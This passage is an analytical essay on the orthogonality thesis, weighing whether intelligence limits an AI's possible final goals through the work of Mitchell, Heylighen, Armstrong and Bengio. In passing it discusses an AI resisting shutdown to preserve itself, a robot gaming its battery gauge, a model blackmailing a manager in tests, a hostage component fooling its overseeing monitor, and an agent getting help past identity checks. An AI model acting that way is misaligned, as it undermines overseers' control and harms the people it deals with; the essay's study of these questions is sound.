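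The needs that physics imposes on a machine are compatible with many different goals. A robot that guards a museum and one that robs it both have to charge their batteries and protect their joints, and they might have the same overheating alarm. Maintaining itself takes some of a machine's time and rules out a few plans, but it doesn't determine what the machine does the rest of the time.

An agent's behavior can depend on whether it values its survival as a final goal or only as a means to something else. For example, suppose a greenhouse robot keeps 90 out of 100 tomato plants alive, and its owner offers to replace it with a newer model that would save 95 and to scrap the old one. The robot should accept if it protects itself only for the sake of the tomatoes, but if its own survival is a final goal, it may refuse, and the extra five plants are unlikely to change its mind. When nobody is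 offering to replace them, the two kinds of robot could behave in exactly the same way.

Man and Damasio want self-preservation to be the machine's own goal, as it is for living things. The first robot would already charge its battery and avoid frost, because it can't water anything if it breaks down. It might also need a quick alarm like the one Sloman and Croucher described, but such an alarm doesn't require survival to be a final goal. Adding survival as a final goal would matter mainly when it conflicts with caring for the tomatoes, such as when somebody wants to switch the robot off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown.

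The stamp collector and the monk had much the same bodily needs but very different ends. Other animals also pursue things that don't meet their needs. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it nourishes them. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths but not one that delivered it directly to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and texture how much a mouthful will help, and rewards the animal before digestion. The estimate is usually good, but it leads animals to seek sweetness even when it doesn't meet a need. Other things that predict relief, such as money, acquire value through learning in the same way.

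A robot that learned by being rewarded for relieving its needs could acquire goals its designers never intended. If the reward came from its battery gauge, the robot might find that holding the needle at "full" is easier than finding a socket. Its need for charge would then have given it the goal of keeping the needle up, which it would pursue until the battery went flat.

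## Whether needing some motive limits which final goals are possible

Mitchell doubts that a highly intelligent machine could be as single-minded as a robot that holds its battery needle at "full" until the battery goes flat. Her 2021 paper lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. She writes that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system of emotions, desires, common sense and a sense of self, and that it is far from clear that these can be separated. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our goals.

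Mitchell's two examples are Bostrom's AI that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips and a superintelligent machine imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's machine has the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and he asks what happens if it concludes that the solution is to have no people. Mitchell objects that both machines are supposed to be superintelligent yet lack basic human common sense. She doesn't claim to have proved them impossible, and at the end of the paper she lists how far emotions, objectives and the body can be separated from the rest of human thinking as an open question.

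She wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says she never dreamed that training on human language and images would get AI to where it is now. But she still has the same doubt. In *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she complains that the success of language models has encouraged people to think intelligence can be "sifted away from the messy world of bodies, emotions, and caring". She cites the models' strange errors as evidence against this view. For example, in tests that Apple researchers reported in 2025, models did worse on simple sums about picking kiwis when the problem mentioned that a few of the kiwis were small. Such errors show that a mind without a body can have uneven abilities, but they don't show that a lack of emotion is the cause. The models have also improved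 a great deal since 2021 without acquiring bodies.

In *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2017) argues that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's architecture instead of adding it as one component. In *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel*, Pessoa (2018) gives the example of an unreliable car that breaks down in the desert at the hottest time of day. The driver needs a quick fix, and emotion supplies the sense of urgency. Pessoa doubts that "true intelligence" can exist without emotion to show an agent what matters to it. By "true intelligence" he means the kind people recognise in each other, not skill at chess or Go.

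The Conscious Entities blog post *Getting Emotional* (2018) finds Pessoa's examples unconvincing and sees no reason why a robot on Mars needs emotion to choose between routes and priorities. The desert case seems open to the same reply. If a quick repair takes ten minutes, a proper one takes three hours, and the robot will overheat in one hour, it only has to compare three numbers. A robot that doesn't know those numbers does need some rougher warning signal, so Pessoa's example supports the guidance claim. But it is little evidence about which final goals are possible, because an ambulance driver and a smuggler have different goals and would both want the quick repair.

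### From some motive to a particular one

Mitchell and Pessoa don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument. To reach the goal-limit claim from what they say, one would need something like this:

1. Every intelligent agent needs some motive.
2. In people, the intelligent agents we know best, the motives are emotions and bodily drives that are closely tied to thinking.
3. So every intelligent agent needs emotions and drives much like ours.
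4. An agent with emotions and drives like ours could not devote itself to just any final goal.
5. So a highly intelligent agent could not hold just any final goal.

The patients who lost their drive give the opening premise some support, and few people would dispute the one about human motives. But they don't imply that every intelligent agent needs emotions like ours. "Every intelligent agent needs some motive" allows each agent to have a different one. "There is some motive that every intelligent agent needs" requires them all to share one. In logical notation, with *a* for agents and *m* for motives, the two statements are:

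∀*a* ∃*m* (*a* has *m*)

∃*m* ∀*a* (*a* has *m*)

The second claim implies the first, but not the other way around. Every guest at a party can have a home address without all of them sharing the same one.

The same gap exists with vehicles. A van can't go anywhere without fuel, but it doesn't follow that every vehicle needs diesel, or that diesel determines where the van goes. The need for fuel affects the journey a little but leaves most destinations open. The driver can't cross a desert wider than the van's range, and may stop in a town only because it has a filling station.

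The comparison is slightly unfair to Mitchell, because diesel can power a trip to any destination, while a motive usually favours particular goals. Hunger, for example, pushes an animal towards food. If every intelligent agent had to be hungry, they would all share at least one aim. A defender of the goal-limit claim therefore needs to find a motive that every intelligent agent must have and show that it rules out many final goals. There are four obvious places to look.

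### Are human intelligence and human emotion inseparable?

EVR's ruined life is part of the best case that intelligence can't be separated from emotion and the body. Mitchell adds research suggesting that people understand many abstract ideas through their bodies. Part of the evidence is that everyday language is full of physical metaphors, as when prices climb or a friend seems distant. If thinking about prices draws on the experience of climbing, it's hard to see how anyone could remove the body and leave the thinking intact.

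The emotion vectors in language models might extend this beyond people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that emotions, or something that does the same job, may be a "convergent solution" to building a generally intelligent system, meaning that quite different routes to intelligence would all lead to it. The paper also acknowledges that the vectors may only be inherited from human text. Studying current language models can't rule this out, because they all learned from people. Finding the same functions in a capable system that had never seen human writing would be much better evidence of convergence.

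However, parts that are inseparable in one design may be separable, or absent, in another. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but argues against tying intelligence in general to a particular kind of body. Mitchell herself told Quanta that many people call AI an alien kind of intelligence, and that it learns and reasons very differently from humans. The more alien it is, the less we can infer from human psychology about the goals it could have.

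Even if every intelligent system needed something like emotion, it might need only the function emotion serves. Urgency, for example, speeds up an agent's decisions but can serve different goals. It could make one agent run to save a child and another run to save a warehouse full of paperclips.

Mitchell's point about common sense needs a similar distinction. A superintelligent climate machine would surely know that people don't want to die for the sake of the atmosphere. If it didn't, it would fail to expect resistance and would plan badly. But it could know this without sharing the wish, like the anthropologist who can predict who will refuse pork. Bostrom's examples require a machine that knows what people want but doesn't care, and Mitchell gives no reason to think that a machine with this knowledge would always care.

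### Does competence need many values?

Heylighen gives the most developed argument that needing some motive limits which final goals are possible. He borrows the idea of *vicarious selectors* from the psychologist Donald Campbell. These are internal tests that do the work of natural selection in advance, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Animals have many of these selectors, and Heylighen thinks the animal never combines them into a single score. They often conflict, which he regards as an advantage. When a twig cracks, fear can override hunger, and an animal approaching food runs away. A machine guided by only one measure would have no such checks.

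Heylighen imagines a paperclip maker that decides to eliminate every obstacle to its plans. It would have to list endless obstacles, such as hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then find the best strategy for each. The strategies would also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but creates a risk of rust. He concludes that no agent could finish this task, however intelligent.

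That is a good argument against an agent that insists on the best possible plan. But the managers of ordinary paperclip factories face the same termites and rust, and they don't finish the list either. They guard against the likeliest problems, buy insurance, and deal with other problems when they arise. A machine could do the same with paperclips as its only final goal. It would value dry storage, sharp tools and accurate weather forecasts as means to more paperclips, just as an antichess program's evaluations all serve one odd aim.

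Heylighen could object that such evaluations aren't really independent of the goal, and that an agent that had to check each of them against the goal would face its original problem again. But it doesn't have to check them every time. A factory worker can follow the rule "keep the steel dry" for years without calculating its effect on output, and the owner can still change the rule if it no longer helps. Heylighen's evidence shows that competent agents need many evaluations. To limit which final goals are possible, he would have to show that agents need many final goals and that these must resemble ours, since a machine could have 40 final goals, one for each kind of stationery.

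Heylighen argues separately that if someone asks a language model for a system that maximises paperclip production, there is no chance that it will suggest using human flesh as raw material. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, forms, far too many to evaluate. The model avoids this search by choosing words that plausibly continue the text, and what counts as plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote its training data.

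He is probably right about the usual answer to that request. But human writing mostly condemns blackmail too, and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still blackmailed a manager in some of Anthropic's tests. Heylighen recommends extra training, or guardrails, to prevent things like blackmail, which suggests that the values a model absorbs from text aren't always enough. He also says that a language model gets its goals from its users, some of whom are criminals. If the same model could help cure a disease or write a blackmail note, and needs guardrails to refuse the second request, its abilities don't seem closely tied to one set of goals.

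### Must every agent value its own survival?

All the intelligent agents that evolution has produced descend from creatures that stayed alive. Heylighen traces the origin of value to the membrane of the first cells, which let in food and kept out poisons. On this view, good and bad first meant good and bad for the organism's survival, and everything else animals care about grew out of that. Damasio's account of homeostasis is similar. If they are right, an agent with nothing at stake might have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

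Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that intelligence needs motivation but deny that the motive has to be survival. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world. Survival takes intelligence because it is hard, and they think another goal could play the same role if it was hard enough. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It sells code fixes, builds small software tools, works out which of these pays best, and asks a human helper to get it past identity checks. This agent has a reason to keep running only until it has earned the money.

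Ma and Narayanan define intelligence to include motivation, along with prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, so their paper is not independent evidence that intelligence needs motives. The point about survival doesn't depend on this definition. It only requires that something other than survival can make one outcome count as better than another, as even a chess program's score does.

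A machine can also protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake, like the greenhouse robot that cared only about its tomatoes. Bostrom expects agents with very different goals to protect themselves too, which makes it easy to mistake survival for a necessary final goal. For a program that can copy itself or change bodies, he thinks preserving its goal may matter more than preserving any particular copy.

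Heylighen can't argue that a need to survive limits which goals machines can have, because he thinks language models are intelligent and have no drive to survive. He points out that if a model's electricity is cut off, the model does nothing to restore it. He takes this as a reason not to fear that AI will seek power. It's only a partial reason, because a model acting as an agent could protect itself in order to complete a task somebody gave it.

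### Does social skill require social emotions?

Mitchell told Nordell (2025), in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, that a human alone is not very smart, and that people owe their intelligence to the society and culture around them. She finds it odd to imagine a superintelligence that stands outside society and pursues one goal "monomaniacally". She also suspects that moral concepts are hard to learn without taking part in the world. "Do no harm" is less simple than it sounds, for example, because parents let a nurse hurt their child with a needle to give a vaccine that will protect the child later. Mitchell says a machine might be able to learn such concepts without active experience, but that nobody knows yet.

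One could argue from this that there is a limit on possible goals. A superintelligence that wanted to achieve much would have to bargain with people, persuade them and predict what they would do. If doing these things well requires sympathy and guilt, then no agent with great social skill could be indifferent to people. The patients whose moral judgements changed after vmPFC damage fit this idea to some extent, since many people with such damage also get on badly with others.

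But sympathy is only one way of predicting people. A swindler can know what a lonely widow hopes for without wanting her to get it. Language models seem to have learned another way from an enormous number of written conversations. They can comfort a user or negotiate a price, and they represent the emotions of fictional characters much as they represent those of the assistant. Whether or not a model feels anything, it has learned a lot about social behaviour without growing up in a family.

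The need for trust supports this premise better than the need for understanding does. People get swindled because they can't see what the swindler wants, but Bostrom considers agents that can inspect each other's goals. He suggests that such an agent might miss out on good deals unless it really valued keeping its promises, which could give it a reason to rewrite its own final goals. Social life can shape what an agent wants in this way, but only where others can check the agent's goals and are powerful enough to be worth dealing with. Even then, the agent needs to add only one goal, so a paperclip maker could come to value honouring its contracts and still want to make paperclips.

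### Possible goals and likely goals

Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Much of the case against the thesis is about which goals a system is likely to acquire from its training, and is more convincing when read that way.

A model that learns from human text picks up human concerns along with human knowledge, so its behaviour will probably be closer to ours than that of a mind chosen at random from all possible minds. Bostrom allows for this when he says that one can sometimes predict a machine's goals from what its designers wanted, or from what it inherited, as when engineers copy a particular human brain. Language models arguably inherit something too, though much less directly. But if future systems learn mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds, human writing will have less influence on what they pursue.

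Training also favours goals with frequent signs of progress, as the games with sparse rewards showed. This makes "pass the tests" easier to instil than "leave the world better in a hundred years", but it doesn't make the likely goals more humane. Heylighen notes that universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish get more papers but thinner ones. A machine could learn to pursue the measure instead of what its designers cared about. So feedback may narrow the range of likely goals and still exclude the ones people most want.

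Competition could also narrow the range of final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from April 2026, grants that reason alone can't force a goal on a mind. But it argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will tend to win. The process would therefore lead to agents that value intelligence for its own sake, rather than human morality or paperclips. However, an agent that wants to make paperclips also has reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence would help it make them. If it pursues intelligence just as eagerly, competition won't favour its rivals. The argument works only if agents that value intelligence for itself have some other advantage, such as spending less effort on paperclips.

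### Armstrong's possible designs

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis as a claim about what is possible. He argues that, with some exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken completely literally. His exceptions are much like Bostrom's, and he adds that an agent can't pursue a goal effectively if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is.

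Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that works with any reward signal. Because no computer can run AIXI, he imagines a similar being, with unlimited resources and some arbitrary goal, whose task is to design the best agent for that goal that could exist in our world. He takes the result to be a highly intelligent agent with that goal. But the best possible design might still be a poor one. If Heylighen were right that single-minded agents are overwhelmed by possibilities, even a perfect designer couldn't make a clever one. Armstrong assumes that Heylighen is wrong, so the thought experiment can't be used to refute him.

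Armstrong's argument from human societies avoids this problem. He says that anyone who denies his thesis for some goal must hold that even a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve it. Suppose that a powerful alien offered humanity a cure for every disease in return for a vast number of paperclips. People would open mines, build factories and fund research into better wire. If the whole society counts as one agent, it has all the emotions, common sense and conflicting values that Mitchell and Heylighen consider important, and it makes paperclips very well. But its members make them to get the cure, and would stop well before turning themselves into paperclips. The example shows that a highly intelligent agent can pursue a strange goal for a long time, but not quite that it can have one as a final goal.

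Another of his designs is meant to bridge that difference. People with a gun to their heads will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the hostage into one program. One part is intelligent and wants to survive. A second, simple part measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the intelligent part if progress stops. Together they pursue whatever the simple part can measure. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that all intelligent agents must value survival, because a designer could use that desire to give the combined system almost any other goal.

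The obvious weakness is that a clever hostage may fool a stupid gunman, as the robot fooled its own battery gauge. Armstrong suggests that a hostage with a fairly human mind might adopt the gunman's goals, which is possible but speculative. He also suggests that a large committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence, but admits that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

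He is more persuasive against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on the same few goals. Designers with unusual goals would do everything they could to stop their machines from drifting towards others. They might fail, but their mistakes could just as easily make the machines' goals more varied as more alike. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

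Armstrong says the first very capable AIs will come from particular teams with particular aims and methods, so he doesn't expect their goals to be random. They may well fall within a narrow range. For those teams, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on an AI's intelligence to give it good goals.

Armstrong's last important argument concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Anyone who built one could connect it to a less intelligent AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So he argues that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle.

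### A predictor with no goals of its own

Some researchers now hope to build something like an oracle. Mitchell told Nordell that Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in modern AI, feels that much of what he created is very dangerous. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a safer kind of system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would be designed to understand the world without having goals about what should happen in it.

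This challenges the motive claim from the opposite side to Mitchell, by suggesting that intelligence might not need a motive if a system can know as much as the best scientists and want nothing. But the motive claim is about action, and a predictor that only answers questions hardly acts, so it is not a counterexample. It also lacks practical intelligence by definition, because it has no goals to serve. It would, however, refute the stronger idea that knowledge and understanding depend on wanting something.

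It would still need quick evaluations, because there are too many theories to test them all. But these would rank theories by how promising they looked, not states of the world by how desirable they were. Developers would also train it to be accurate, which is different from giving it a wish for its forecasts to come true. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail this week, and customers will panic if they hear a high number. A system that wanted its forecasts to come true could say 95 percent and cause the failure. A system without that wish could still have this problem, since "95 percent" and "5 percent" might each turn out to be accurate once people had heard it. Developers could try to avoid this by asking for the probability that the bank would fail if nobody heard the answer.

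Goals return as soon as anyone uses the answers to decide what to do. A short program could give each plan a score like this:

score of a plan = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

The predictor supplies the probabilities, and somebody else supplies the values. Suppose the predictor is nearly certain that a tonne of steel would make a million paperclips, and that selling it instead would pay for 250 school meals. A program that values only paperclips will make paperclips, while one that values only meals will sell the steel, though both use the same predictions. Heylighen calls this separation of knowledge from values convenient for mathematics but highly unrealistic for living things. He may be right about living things, and he could add that the formula doesn't explain where the plans come from, since there are too many to score them all.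 But the program could use the predictor to work out what an experienced paperclip manufacturer would probably do next, and consider only those plans. That would work less well for goals that nobody has ever pursued, at least until the predictor modelled the subject well enough to generate plans without an expert to imitate.

If a person reads the answers and decides what to do, the goals are that person's. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using their system as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The guardrail would block an action with a 3 percent chance of causing harm if the limit were 1 percent, but allow it if the limit were 5 percent. The predictor needn't prefer either result, but the system as a whole acts on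 a preference that its owners chose.

Bengio's proposal therefore depends on understanding being separable from human-like desires, which Mitchell doubts. If understanding the world well enough always brought such desires, Bengio's predictor would acquire them as it improved. If it became highly capable without them, people could use it to pursue a very wide range of goals, including ones Bengio would hate.
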